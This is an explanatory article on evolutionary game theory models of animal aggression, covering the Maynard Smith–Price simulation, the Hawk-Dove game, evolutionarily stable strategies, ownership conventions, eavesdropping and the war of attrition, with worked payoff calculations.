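# The evolution of aggression in game theory and artificial-life simulations

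## What selection acts on when animals or programs fight

In evolutionary theory, aggression is behaviour that risks or imposes injury or other losses in order to win a resource from a rival or remove the rival. Evolutionary game theory studies when such behaviour spreads by modelling contests as games in which better players leave more offspring. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, set out the field's first models of fighting. From the 1980s, programmers and roboticists bred fighting programs, simulated creatures and robots under the same kind of selection. Their work is part of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and machines. Researchers in both fields study when selection favours harming rivals and fighting despite the losses, and when it restrains both.

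### Why so many fights are harmless

The subject began with the question of why animals often fight in ways that limit injury. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backward that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight. Maynard Smith and Price collected these cases because they look like bad designs. The winner of such a fight gains mates, territory or rank, and therefore leaves more offspring than the loser, so one would expect selection to have produced the best possible weapons and fights to the death.

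Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions), described restraint in fights between male cichlid fish. Two males begin with broadside displays, go on to beating with their tails and end by pulling each other by the mouth. Sometimes one fish is ready for the last stage a few seconds early and thrusts, jaws open, at the bare flank of a rival that is still displaying, but it stops before its teeth touch. A review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book in the London Review of Books retells the case and adds that Lorenz probably exaggerated how common such restraint is, though its existence in some species was never in doubt.

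Restraint in animal fights was usually explained as a benefit to the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, cites Julian Huxley as representative of this view. Huxley argued that dangerous weapons are rare in fights within a species because their use "would militate against the survival of the species". Fitter, in *On Aggression by Konrad Lorenz*, summarised Lorenz's similar view that evolution ritualises aggression so that it does not endanger the species. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lorenz also thought fighting was useful because it spreads the members of a species evenly over their habitat.

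Restraint is hard to explain if it harms the animal that shows it and helps the rest of the herd. Within any herd, unrestrained fighters win more mates, so restrained animals become rarer each generation, however much restraint helps the herd. Restraint can last only through group selection, in which herds full of reckless fighters die out, or send out fewer colonists, fast enough to offset the decline that occurs within herds every generation. A single reckless migrant can also start that decline in a herd that had no reckless fighters. If the group is the whole species, group selection is even less likely to preserve restraint, because species go extinct far less often than animals breed.

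V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their own numbers so as not to exhaust their food. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he knew that less prudent animals could undercut such restraint from within a group, but thought that selection between groups would easily outweigh this. David Lack, George C. Williams and Maynard Smith disagreed. Their criticism did not prove that group selection never happens, and Maynard Smith and Price allowed that it could work in rather special circumstances. But Maynard Smith and Price doubted that such circumstances could explain why so many species fight with restraint and have anatomy suited to it. If they were right, restraint would have to benefit the individual that shows it, and they wrote a computer simulation to find out whether that was possible even in theory.

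### Fitness and frequency

A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation the animal may meet. It requires no thought, since a snake can inherit the rule "wrestle, never bite". A strategy's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and a payoff in the models is the contribution that one contest makes to fitness. Maynard Smith regarded this as the main reason why game theory suits animals, perhaps better than it suits people. Anyone who models a human conflict has to place money and death on a single scale of preference, which is hard to do, whereas outcomes for animals can be measured in offspring. For programs, the experimenter either chooses the scale, by deciding which scores get a program copied, or lets the programs copy themselves and counts the copies.

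An animal's fitness can depend on how its opponents behave. In a simple example, animals meet in random pairs and compete for a resource that gives the winner 4 units more reproductive success than the loser will find elsewhere. A serious injury reduces reproductive success by 10 units. Doves display, and run if attacked. Hawks attack, and stop only when they are injured or the rival runs.

- Two Doves get 2 each on average.
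- A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole 4, and the Dove gets 0.
- Two Hawks fight until one is hurt. Each wins half the time, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

A negative payoff is a deduction from the offspring the animal would otherwise have had.

A mutation, a random change in an inherited strategy, can produce one Hawk in a population of Doves. It earns 4 per contest while the Doves around it earn 2, and its offspring inherit its strategy. When Hawks make up a tenth of the population, a Hawk averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−3) = 3.3, against 1.8 for a Dove. When they make up nine tenths, a Hawk averages −2.3 and a Dove 0.2. Hawks do worse in the second population, although they behave the same way, because most of their opponents are also Hawks. Biologists call a strategy's fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the strategy and its alternatives are.

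### When a strategy is stable

When a strategy's value depends on how common it is, it makes little sense to ask which strategy is best. Maynard Smith and Price instead looked for a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade by selection. They called this an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

Write E(S, T) for the expected payoff to an animal that plays S against one that plays T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

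1. E(S, S) > E(T, S), or
2. E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

The two conditions come from comparing the average payoffs of residents and mutants. Let mutants playing T make up a tiny share ε of a very large population in which animals meet at random. Residents playing S average (1 − ε)E(S, S) + εE(S, T), and mutants average (1 − ε)E(T, S) + εE(T, T). Because ε is tiny, the first terms determine which type does better unless they are equal. If they are equal, the difference depends on the second terms, which come from the rare meetings with a mutant.

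Ties in payoff matter because they allow mutants to accumulate by chance. In a population of animals that display harmlessly but fight back if attacked, a mutant that displays but never fights back earns exactly the same as the residents, because nobody attacks. Neither condition for evolutionary stability is then met.

An ESS may be mixed, meaning that an animal plays a strategy such as Hawk with a fixed probability. A game can also have several ESSs, and the population's starting composition then determines where it ends up. An ESS is not necessarily good for the population that adopts it. The definition also assumes an effectively infinite population, whereas a single mutant in a group of ten makes up a tenth of the group.

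Sigmund, in *The Emergence of Evolutionary Stability*, calls the ESS the foundation stone of evolutionary game theory. But it is a test applied to a population already at rest, and it leaves open how the population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the motion. They assumed that each individual has one parent, inherits its strategy and keeps it for life. If the number of animals playing strategy i grows at a rate equal to its fitness, then its share of the population obeys

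dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

The replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), gives the rate at which strategy i's share of the population, xᵢ, changes. The equation multiplies by xᵢ because a more common strategy has more parents to pass it on. The fitness fᵢ is the payoff to strategy i in the current population, and f̄ is the average fitness of all strategies, weighted by their shares. A strategy's share grows when its fitness is above this average and shrinks when it is below.

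When Hawks make up a tenth of the population in the example, the average payoff is 0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.95, and the Hawk share rises at a rate of 0.1 × (3.3 − 1.95) = 0.135 per unit of time. When Hawks make up nine tenths, the average payoff is −2.05 and their share falls at a rate of 0.225. A strategy whose share is zero stays at zero, so it can only be introduced by mutation, which the equation does not include.

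Evolutionary stability and stability under the replicator equation mostly agree. Taylor and Jonker proved that, under a mild technical condition, a population disturbed slightly from an ESS returns to it under the replicator equation. With two strategies, the converse also holds. With three or more, it can fail, and a population may return to a mix that is not an ESS. This can happen because a group of mutants playing different strategies may have a higher average payoff than the residents, but the mutants with the highest payoffs outgrow the others and change the mix that gave the group its advantage.

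### Four things that pass for aggression

*Violence of Man* criticized Lorenz for never clearly defining aggression, a word that covers several different acts. One is fighting over a resource, as Hawks do in the Hawk-Dove game. The attacker gains from getting the resource, even if its rival leaves without a fight.

Predation is attacking in order to eat. The Spectator's *Fighting Instinct* (1966) notes that Lorenz excluded it from aggression, by which he meant fighting between members of one species. A predator's victim is itself the resource, so the attack fails if the victim gets away.

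Spite is harming oneself in order to harm another, with no prize to be won. W. D. Hamilton first worked out how selection might favour it in 1970.

Punishment also harms both the punisher and the target, but it is a response to a particular act, such as cheating or refusing to share. The punisher can recover its loss if the target then behaves differently.

Biologists sort social acts by what they do to the fitness of the actor and of the recipient:

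| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Predation and successful fights over resources both count as selfishness. Punishment belongs in the same cell as spite if its effects end with the penalty, but in the top row if the target's better behaviour later makes up for the punisher's loss.

Which cell of the table an act belongs in also depends on how much of the actor's life is counted. When a Hawk meets another Hawk, running would give it 0 and its rival 4, while fighting gives each an average of −3. Fighting lowers its own payoff by 3 and its rival's by 7, which looks like spite. But the same rule, "always attack", gains 4 from every Dove, so it does well where Doves are plentiful. The table is therefore best read as a summary of effects over a lifetime, since a single fight reveals little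 about which cell a behaviour belongs in.

### Selection and gradient training

Selection makes a population more or less aggressive by changing which individuals are in it, without any individual learning to behave differently. In a population of a thousand programs, for example, each might have a fixed rule for when to attack. The programs play, and each leaves copies in proportion to its score. A few copies contain random errors, most of them useless. Rules that score above average become more common in the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

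Gradient training changes a single agent, which neither reproduces nor replaces others. The agent's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training moves each one a small step in the direction that raises the agent's own expected reward. Suppose an agent plays Hawk with probability q, and a tenth of its opponents are Hawks. Attacking earns 3.3 on average and displaying earns 1.8, so expected reward rises with q at a rate of 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, and training increases q. If nine tenths of its opponents are Hawks, the rate is −2.5, and training reduces q.

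In this example both processes push the same way because reinforcement learning resembles selection. When many agents adjust their habits in proportion to the rewards they receive, their combined behaviour approximates the replicator equation (Jansson, 2026, *Modelling cultural evolution*). Reward then acts as fitness, though it measures how firmly an agent keeps a habit more than how widely the habit spreads.

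A rival's loss counts differently in evolution and in reward training. The replicator equation compares a strategy's payoff with the population average, so a strategy benefits as much when every other strategy's payoff falls by 1 as when its own rises by 1. A single animal can shift that average by hurting one neighbour in a small population, but not in a huge one. An agent trained on its own reward benefits from a rival's loss only if the loss later brings it reward or the designer included the rival's score in the reward.

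### Arms races and cycles

So far the opponents have come from a fixed list. In coevolution the opponents evolve too, and each side's fitness depends on the other. This can lead to an arms race, in which each side keeps improving in response to the other. Longer horns favour thicker skulls, which favour still longer horns, and later fighters would beat earlier ones if they could meet.

Strategies can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A population of A then gives way to C, then to B, then to A again. Maynard Smith reported that games with three strategies can lack an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), and that a simulated population playing one such game cycled without settling.

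A population can cycle even around an ESS. Taylor and Jonker described a three-strategy game in which, under the continuous equation, the population spirals slowly inward to the stable mix in almost closed loops. If the same population breeds in separate generations, each step can overshoot, and the loops may widen instead.

An arms race and a cycle are hard to tell apart from the latest contest alone, since in both the new type beats the old. Testing the newest fighters against opponents from many generations back shows the difference.

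## Hawk, Dove and limited fighting, from 1973

### The 1973 simulation

To find out whether restraint could pay the individual, Maynard Smith and Price simulated fights between pairs of equally strong animals that take turns to move. On each move an animal uses a conventional tactic, such as wrestling, or a dangerous one, such as biting, or else it retreats and loses. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then always retreats. No animal remembers earlier contests. There were five strategies:

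- **Mouse** uses only conventional tactics and runs from the first dangerous move before it can get hurt.
- **Hawk** uses only dangerous tactics until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent leaves.
- **Bully** attacks, turns conventional if the opponent hits back, and retreats if the opponent does so again.
- **Retaliator** fights conventionally but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
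- **Prober-Retaliator** behaves like Retaliator, except that 5% of the time it makes an unprovoked dangerous move. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back and reverts to conventional tactics if it does.

An animal scored 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury and −2 for each dangerous move that only scratched it. An animal that escaped serious injury also received up to 20 for the time and energy saved in a short contest. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings of the five strategies, including each strategy against itself. The table shows the average payoff to the strategy on the left against the opponent at the top.

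| | Hawk | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

In a population almost entirely of Hawks, how well a strategy does depends on its payoff in the Hawk column. Hawks average −19.5 because they fight each other until one is badly hurt, while a Mouse averages 19.5 by leaving at once. Mice would therefore spread among Hawks, but a population of Mice could also be invaded, since a Hawk or a Bully earns 80.0 in it.

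Hawks fail in a population of Retaliators, where they score −18.1 on average and Retaliators score 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price argued that restraint benefits an animal because retaliation puts attackers at a disadvantage and because an animal that retreats unhurt may get another chance to mate.

Maynard Smith and Price also described species in which these reasons would not hold. If retreating were as bad as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal whose reproduction depends entirely on one fight, Hawk would be the best strategy. Hawk would also become stable, they wrote, if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, because the advantage would go to whoever struck first. This second claim holds only if the first blow also catches animals that try to flee. The simulated Mouse always escapes before it can get hurt, so it would still score about 20 among Hawks,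 while two Hawks would average about −10 against each other. They expected such species to be rare, since very dangerous weapons would also harm relatives who carry the same genes.

### Is Retaliator really stable?

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better among Retaliators, "though Mouse does equally well". But Retaliator does not meet their paper's formal definition of an ESS, because Retaliator and Mouse both earn 29.0 whether the opponent is a Retaliator or a Mouse. Selection therefore does not remove Mice, which can accumulate by chance.

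As Mice accumulate among Retaliators, Prober-Retaliators can begin to spread. If the Mice's share is m, a Prober-Retaliator earns 26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m, which exceeds the Retaliators' 29.0 once m passes about 7%. But Mice earn only 17.2 against Prober-Retaliators, while Retaliators earn 23.1, so the Mice decline. Once Mice are rare, Retaliators again do better than Prober-Retaliators. A Hawk could not invade the original mixture of Mice and Retaliators until Mice made up nearly half of it. The population can therefore move away from Retaliator and return while fighting stays limited. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that real populations would always contain some Mice, because young, old and sick animals behave that way whatever their genes.

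A more serious problem for the conclusion that selection favours limited fighting is that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. Gale and Eaves found this outcome in 1975, according to Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), and the payoffs in the table confirm it. When Hawks make up 58% of the mixture, Hawks and Bullies both average 20.4. A Mouse would earn 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none can spread. Retaliators do badly because they fight every Hawk to the end.

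Two species with the same weapons and the same prizes could therefore settle into different ways of fighting, depending on how their ancestors behaved. Maynard Smith and Parker were not troubled by this, and compared it with the different ways in which ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos evolved to move fast over open plains. But it weakens the result, because the simulation shows that individual selection can preserve restraint once most animals retaliate, but not how a population of Hawks and Bullies would reach that point.

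### The Hawk-Dove game

Maynard Smith said in a filmed interview for Web of Stories that he invented the Hawk-Dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people were talking about hawks and doves. The game leaves out probing and retaliation. V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of injury. The payoffs to the animal on the left are as follows, with figures for the earlier example of V = 4 and C = 10.

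| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Suppose that a share p of the population are Hawks. A Hawk then averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove averages (1 − p)V/2. Subtracting the Dove's payoff from the Hawk's leaves

(V − pC)/2.

Hawks do better than Doves when their share of the population, p, is below V/C and worse when it is above, so selection moves p to V/C from either side. If the value of the prize (V) is greater than the harm from an injury (C), Hawks do better at every p and take over.

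The same value, V/C, is the probability P with which each animal plays Hawk in a mixed ESS. Every strategy has the same expected payoff against these animals, so P is stable if a resident does better against a mutant than another mutant does. If mutants play Hawk with a different probability P′, the resident's advantage is C(P − P′)²/2, which is always positive.

With V = 4 and C = 10, Hawks make up 40% of the population. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests, the only ones that end in injury. Both types have an average payoff of 1.2, whereas a population of only Doves would average 2. Selection has therefore reduced the average payoff by two fifths compared with an all-Dove population, but no animal can do better by changing its behaviour.

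More dangerous weapons reduce this loss. If an injury loses an animal 20 instead of 10, the Hawk share halves to 20%, and only 4% of meetings turn into fights. The average payoff rises to 1.6 because injuries are a quarter as common and only twice as bad. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, observed that whether one calls this restraint depends on what one expected. Animals in the model do not always fight as hard as they can, but they fight far more than is good for the population.

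Adding Retaliators to this game reproduces the two outcomes of the 1973 simulation. A Retaliator earns −3 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove or another Retaliator. In a population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, a rare Retaliator averages 0 while the residents average 1.2, so Retaliators cannot spread. In a population of Retaliators, a rare Hawk averages −3 while the Retaliators average 2, so Hawks cannot spread unless Doves have first drifted above 71% of the population.

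### Aggressive individuals or occasional aggression

If 40% of the moves in a population are Hawk, four animals in ten might attack in every contest while the others never do, or every animal might attack in 40% of its contests. In the second case, no animal is more aggressive than the rest. Maynard Smith allowed for both possibilities in 1974. An opponent faces the same odds in either case, and the replicator equation represents them identically.

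Some animals do mix their behaviour. Male dung flies look for mates both on cow pats and on the grass just upwind of them. Maynard Smith and Parker reported that males in the two places had equal mating success, as expected if the mixture is stable, and that single males divided their time between pat and grass. The flies are choosing where to search rather than whether to fight, but they show that an individual can alternate between two behaviours, as a mixed strategy requires.

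In a finite population, chance can affect whether the stable mixture comes from pure Hawks and Doves or from randomisers, animals that play the mixture themselves. Theorists had expected that randomisers would almost certainly displace the pure types if the population was large enough. Simulations that Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith published in 1998 contradicted this, and Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explained why in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. In their model, when two animals of different types meet, one replaces the other, and the type with the higher expected payoff is somewhat more likely to survive. Selection soon brings the overall frequency of Hawk moves to V/C. All three types then do equally well, and their shares drift randomly.

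The drift is biased towards randomisers. By chance there are sometimes too many Hawks or too many Doves, and as selection corrects the imbalance, it tends to leave slightly more randomisers than before. In a larger population, the chance movements and the bias weaken together, so the randomisers' prospects stop improving with size. Nunn and colleagues derived a formula for the case C = 2V, which gives the randomisers a 51% chance of taking over if the three types start in equal numbers, compared with 33% if there were no bias.

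Over a longer period, mutation favours the randomisers, which are aggressive only some of the time. A single mutant randomiser can invade a population of pure Hawks and Doves, though its chance is small and inversely proportional to population size, but pure types have almost no chance of displacing established randomisers. A population split between pure Hawks and Doves can still last a very long time, because the expected time before either type disappears grows exponentially with population size.

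### Letting the owner win

Real contestants usually differ in some way that both can see, such as which one arrived first. Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that an arbitrary difference could settle contests of endurance, which the 1973 paper had also modelled. He and Parker later extended the argument to Hawks and Doves. In the strategy biologists call Bourgeois, an animal plays Hawk when it owns the resource and Dove when it is the intruder.

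If every animal is the owner in half its contests, Bourgeois animals average 2 against each other, because the owner takes the 4 and the intruder leaves. Neither a Hawk nor a Dove can invade, because each averages less than 2 against Bourgeois animals. A Hawk gets 4 as owner but −3 as intruder, an average of 0.5, and a Dove gets 2 as owner and nothing as intruder, an average of 1.

Bourgeois can also invade the mixture of 40% Hawks. Against the residents it earns an average of 1.2, the same as they earn against each other. But Bourgeois animals average 2 when they meet each other, while residents average only 0.8 against them. As Bourgeois spreads, fights disappear and the average payoff rises back to 2, the same as in an all-Dove population, but now Hawks cannot invade.

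But ownership is an arbitrary cue in this calculation, and animals could equally well settle the matter by which of them was facing the sun. A rule by which owners always give way to intruders would produce the same payoffs. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, emphasised that this mirror image of Bourgeois is stable whenever Bourgeois is, although there is no satisfactory explanation for its absence in nature.

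Maynard Smith and Parker showed that even when animals differ in size, a convention that the larger one retreats can be stable if fights are dangerous and size is an unreliable guide to who will win. With V = 4 and C = 10, a larger animal that broke the convention would do worse than by retreating unless it won more than 71% of its fights. The calculation assumes that both animals know for certain which is larger. If they sometimes judge wrongly, both may escalate.

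Field observations seemed to support Bourgeois. Male speckled wood butterflies occupy patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, and Davies reported in 1978 that the resident always wins. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) thought there was little doubt that ownership settles contests without escalation. Researchers had tried hard to show that the resource was worth more to its owner. He wrote that it sometimes was, but that this was usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway. Animals also use cues that help predict who would win a fight. Funnel-web spiders vibrate the web early in a fight, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the likely loser's back can make it the winner.

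Grafen found a gap in the theory. V and C are measured against what an animal can expect if it retreats, which depends on how the rest of the population behaves. Suppose territories last a long time, no animal can breed without one, and vacant ones are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose from an injury. If C is 1 instead of 10, an intruder that fights averages (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, while one that retreats gets 0. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It means Bourgeois can be stable only where a single contest does not matter much.

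This objection does not apply to the butterflies, since patches of sunlight soon move or vanish and others appear. But Grafen doubted that the intruders were looking for a fight. An animal that knows it will give way to the owner has no reason to approach one, so the butterflies were probably checking whether a patch was free. Similar behaviour could mislead observers of long-lasting territories. An intruder might test several owners, leave each time, and then fight the weakest in earnest. The observers would record many easy victories for owners and one real fight, in which ownership may not have mattered. Owners may also win because they are stronger. Kokko and colleagues cite evidence that butterflies basking in a sunny patch warm up and fight better, though later work questioned it.

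Kokko and colleagues then modeled the dependence that Grafen had noticed. Owners breed, and animals without territories either wait for an owner to die or try to drive one out. Fights can kill the loser, so frequent fighting leaves fewer competitors and more vacancies, which makes waiting more attractive. In the model, a population in which neither owners nor intruders are ever willing to fight is never stable. Respect for owners can be stable, particularly if fights are risky and owners often die of other causes. If animals without territories die quickly and seldom find a vacancy, everyone fights, much as Grafen had argued.

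The mirror-image rule, by which owners step aside, is still stable in the model whenever full respect for owners is. The model does offer a reason why populations seldom arrive at that rule. If their ancestors had no respect for ownership, they are most likely to evolve partial or complete respect. Like the argument about Hawks and Bullies, this explanation depends on history, and it is only as reliable as the assumption about how the ancestors behaved. The animal evidence does not yet settle the matter. Kokko and colleagues reviewed it and found that many experiments could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from its success in fighting.

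### Fighting in front of an audience

In the 1973 table, an animal would do best to run from a Hawk if it could recognise one. Maynard Smith and Price saw that if animals did this, selection would favour faking uncontrollable rage, and then favour rivals that stood their ground against the fakers. A signal that no animal could fake would be more useful. They suggested musth, a periodic state in bull elephants during which dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep their distance.

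An animal can also learn about a rival by watching its earlier fights. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added such eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game and showed that selection favours some eavesdropping whenever losing an escalated fight does more harm than the prize is worth.

An example with V = 4 and C = 10 shows why. An eavesdropper plays Hawk against an animal that lost its last contest and Dove against one that won. In a population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, 80% of the Hawks won their last contest but only 30% of the Doves did. The eavesdropper therefore avoids fighting most Hawks and attacks most Doves, and its average payoff per contest is 1.8, compared with 1.2 for the residents.

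Eavesdropping reduces injuries for a lone eavesdropper but increases them once eavesdroppers are common. The three types earn equal payoffs when about 40% of the population are Hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% Doves. About 33% of meetings then become escalated fights, compared with 16% without eavesdropping, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to about 0.4. Eavesdroppers, which attack any animal that has just lost, have replaced most of the Doves, and two eavesdroppers that have both just lost will attack each other. Winning is also worth more than the prize, because eavesdroppers yield to the winner in its next contest.

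It is uncertain how many species behave like this. *The role of intrasexual competition on the evolution of male-male courtship display*, a systematic review of 71 species chosen because males court other males, found evidence of eavesdropping in 15 of them. According to *A nocturnal rail with a simple territorial call eavesdrops on interactions*, researchers have thoroughly tested only a fairly small number of bird species.

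## Contests of endurance and fights to the death, 1973 to 1990

In the Hawk-Dove game, two Doves that meet get V/2 each, as if they could settle who takes the prize at no cost. Maynard Smith pointed out in 1974 that the case for limited fighting depended on this kind of assumption. Deer can settle a contest fairly safely by locking antlers and pushing, because the stronger one wins. Other animals only display at each other, and the display is little or no guide to who would win a real fight. The animal that continues longer wins, and biologists call such a contest a war of attrition.

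### Why persistence has to vary

Each animal in the model has a maximum time for which it is prepared to continue. Time is measured in units of fitness, so continuing for a time x reduces an animal's fitness by x. The contest ends when the less persistent animal leaves, so both lose the same amount. If the prize v is 10 and the rivals are prepared to continue for 3 and 8, the loser gets −3 and the winner gets 10 − 3 = 7.

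No fixed persistence time is evolutionarily stable. If every animal persists for 4 and chance breaks the ties, each averages 10/2 − 4 = 1. A mutant that persists for slightly longer than 4 wins every contest and gets 6, so longer times spread. But once the usual time exceeds 5, the average payoff is negative, and a mutant that leaves at once does better by getting 0.

A stable strategy must therefore draw its time at random from some distribution p(x), or else the population must contain animals with different fixed times in the same proportions. Let S(m) be the probability that a rival would persist beyond time m. An animal that always persists for m then earns

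E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (v − x)p(x)dx − mS(m).

The integral covers rivals that leave before m, and the last term covers those that do not. Every time in the stable mix must earn the same, or selection would favour the times that earn more. Suppose an animal that has reached time m stays for a further short time δ. It pays δ if its rival is still there, which has probability S(m), and it wins v if the rival leaves during that time, which has probability p(m)δ. The gain and the loss balance when

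vp(m) = S(m).

A rival that is still present must therefore leave at a constant rate of 1/v, however long the contest has already lasted. Only the exponential distribution has this property:

p(x) = (1/v)e^(−x/v).

Against this distribution every strategy earns the same, so stability depends on how residents and mutants do against a mutant. A resident that meets a mutant with a fixed time m averages 2ve^(−m/v) − v, while two such mutants average v/2 − m against each other. The resident's advantage is

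2ve^(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m,

which is positive for every m. With v = 10 it is smallest when m is about 6.9, and even there it is 1.9.

Maynard Smith's proof covered mutants that persist for a fixed time. If a mutant's times vary, the resident's advantage is the integral of (S(t) − Q(t))² over all t, where S(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the resident and the mutant persist beyond t. The integral is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so no mutant with a different distribution can invade. Bishop and Cannings published a general treatment of the war of attrition in 1978.

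### Spending the whole prize

With v = 10, the animals are prepared to continue for 10 on average, but the average contest lasts only 5 because it ends when the less persistent animal leaves. Each animal therefore loses 5 on average and wins the prize half the time. Their combined losses equal the prize's value of 10, so the average net gain is zero. In about 14% of contests, even the winner loses more than the prize is worth.

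Maynard Smith explained that v is only the winner's advantage over the loser, in reply to the objection that animals would starve if they burned all the energy in their food by fighting over it. In a contest over food, v is the energy the loser needs to find a similar item. An average net gain of zero therefore means that the animals do no better than if they had given up the prize without a contest. If they all left after a very short random time, each would gain nearly 5 on average, but longer times would then spread.

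Displays that drain both contestants also make dangerous fights more common. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −10, two Doves that settle their contest by a war of attrition average 0 instead of 2. Hawks and Doves then do equally well when Hawks make up 57% of the population, up from 40%. Two Hawks meet in 33% of contests instead of 16%, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.

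An animal could save time by showing how long it meant to continue, but selection opposes such signals. If animals could exaggerate, every animal would signal that it would never leave. If the signals were accurate, a rival could outlast any animal that revealed a time shorter than v and ignore the rest. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that animals display at constant intensity until they leave. He cited observations of Siamese fighting fish, whose contests vary greatly in length and whose eventual winners and losers behave alike until close to the end. The varied lengths alone only weakly support the model, since hidden differences between the fish could also produce them.

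### When the rivals differ

As with Hawks and Doves, an arbitrary difference between the rivals can settle the contest. Suppose the first to arrive is prepared to persist for 12 and the second leaves at once. Each animal arrives first in half its contests, so it averages 5 and loses nothing by waiting. A mutant that ignores the order of arrival averages 5 − m/2 if it always persists for a time m shorter than 12, and 4 if it always persists for longer than 12.

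Hans Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons, which Maynard Smith cited, fits this rule. Kummer gave a male 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, he did not challenge the first for her. When Kummer reversed the males' roles with another female, the first to arrive again kept her, so a difference in strength cannot explain both results. The opposite rule, by which the first to arrive gives way, may also exist in nature. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) reports that when a disturbed spider of the Mexican species *Oecobius civitas* enters another's hiding place, the occupant leaves.

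These rules depend on a threat that the animals seldom carry out. Parker and Rubenstein noted in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that members of a population at such an ESS normally never show what they would do in a fight. If later arrivals always leave, a mutant first arrival that is prepared to persist for only 3 loses nothing. Such mutants can accumulate by chance until later arrivals do better by staying.

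Occasional mistakes about who has which role keep the threat in use. They also make one rule more stable than its opposite if the prize is worth more to one side. Suppose the prize is worth 12 to an owner and 8 to an intruder, and the rule is that owners persist. If an intruder mistakes itself for the owner, both animals persist. One of them is wrong, so the prize is worth an average of 10 to the two animals, and each leaves at a rate of 1/10.

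An intruder that knows its role could also stay, in case its rival is about to leave. It would gain 8 × 1/10 = 0.8 per unit of time but lose 1, so it does better to leave. If the rule instead required owners to leave, an owner that stayed would gain 12 × 1/10 = 1.2 per unit of time and lose 1, so owners would stay and the rule would break down. Hammerstein and Parker (1981) developed a theory specifically for contests of this kind in *The asymmetric war of attrition*. If one rival also loses more per unit of time than the other, the animal with the higher ratio of prize value to loss per unit of time should persist.

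That result requires both animals to have a fairly good idea of which one has more to gain. Hunger, for example, may be hard for a rival to see. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) credits Bishop and Cannings with solving the case in which each animal knows only what the prize is worth to itself. Each animal then stays for a definite time, which is longer the more it values the prize. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, an animal that values the prize at 10 leaves after 3.9 units of time and one that values it at 15 leaves after 12.7. The average net gain is 3.3 instead of zero, because the prize goes to the animal that values it more and rivals that value it little leave early.

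Nalebuff and Riley showed that this outcome is one of infinitely many if the rivals differ in some visible way, even one as irrelevant as colour. For example, animals of one colour can persist while those of the other usually give in, with occasional serious challenges, much as in a pecking order. But if there is a small chance that an animal becomes enraged and never gives up, only one equilibrium remains. In that equilibrium, neither colour is more persistent if both value the prize equally.

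### Learning about a rival during the fight

In these models the contestants learn nothing about each other's strength as they fight. Dung flies seem to use such information. A male guards his mate while she lays her eggs, and another male sometimes grabs her and struggles with him. Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, used these struggles to test the war of attrition. An observer can see only how long the loser persisted, so they had to work out the distribution of struggle lengths that the model predicts. If both males draw their persistence times from the same exponential distribution, the lengths of the struggles should also be exponentially distributed, with half the mean.

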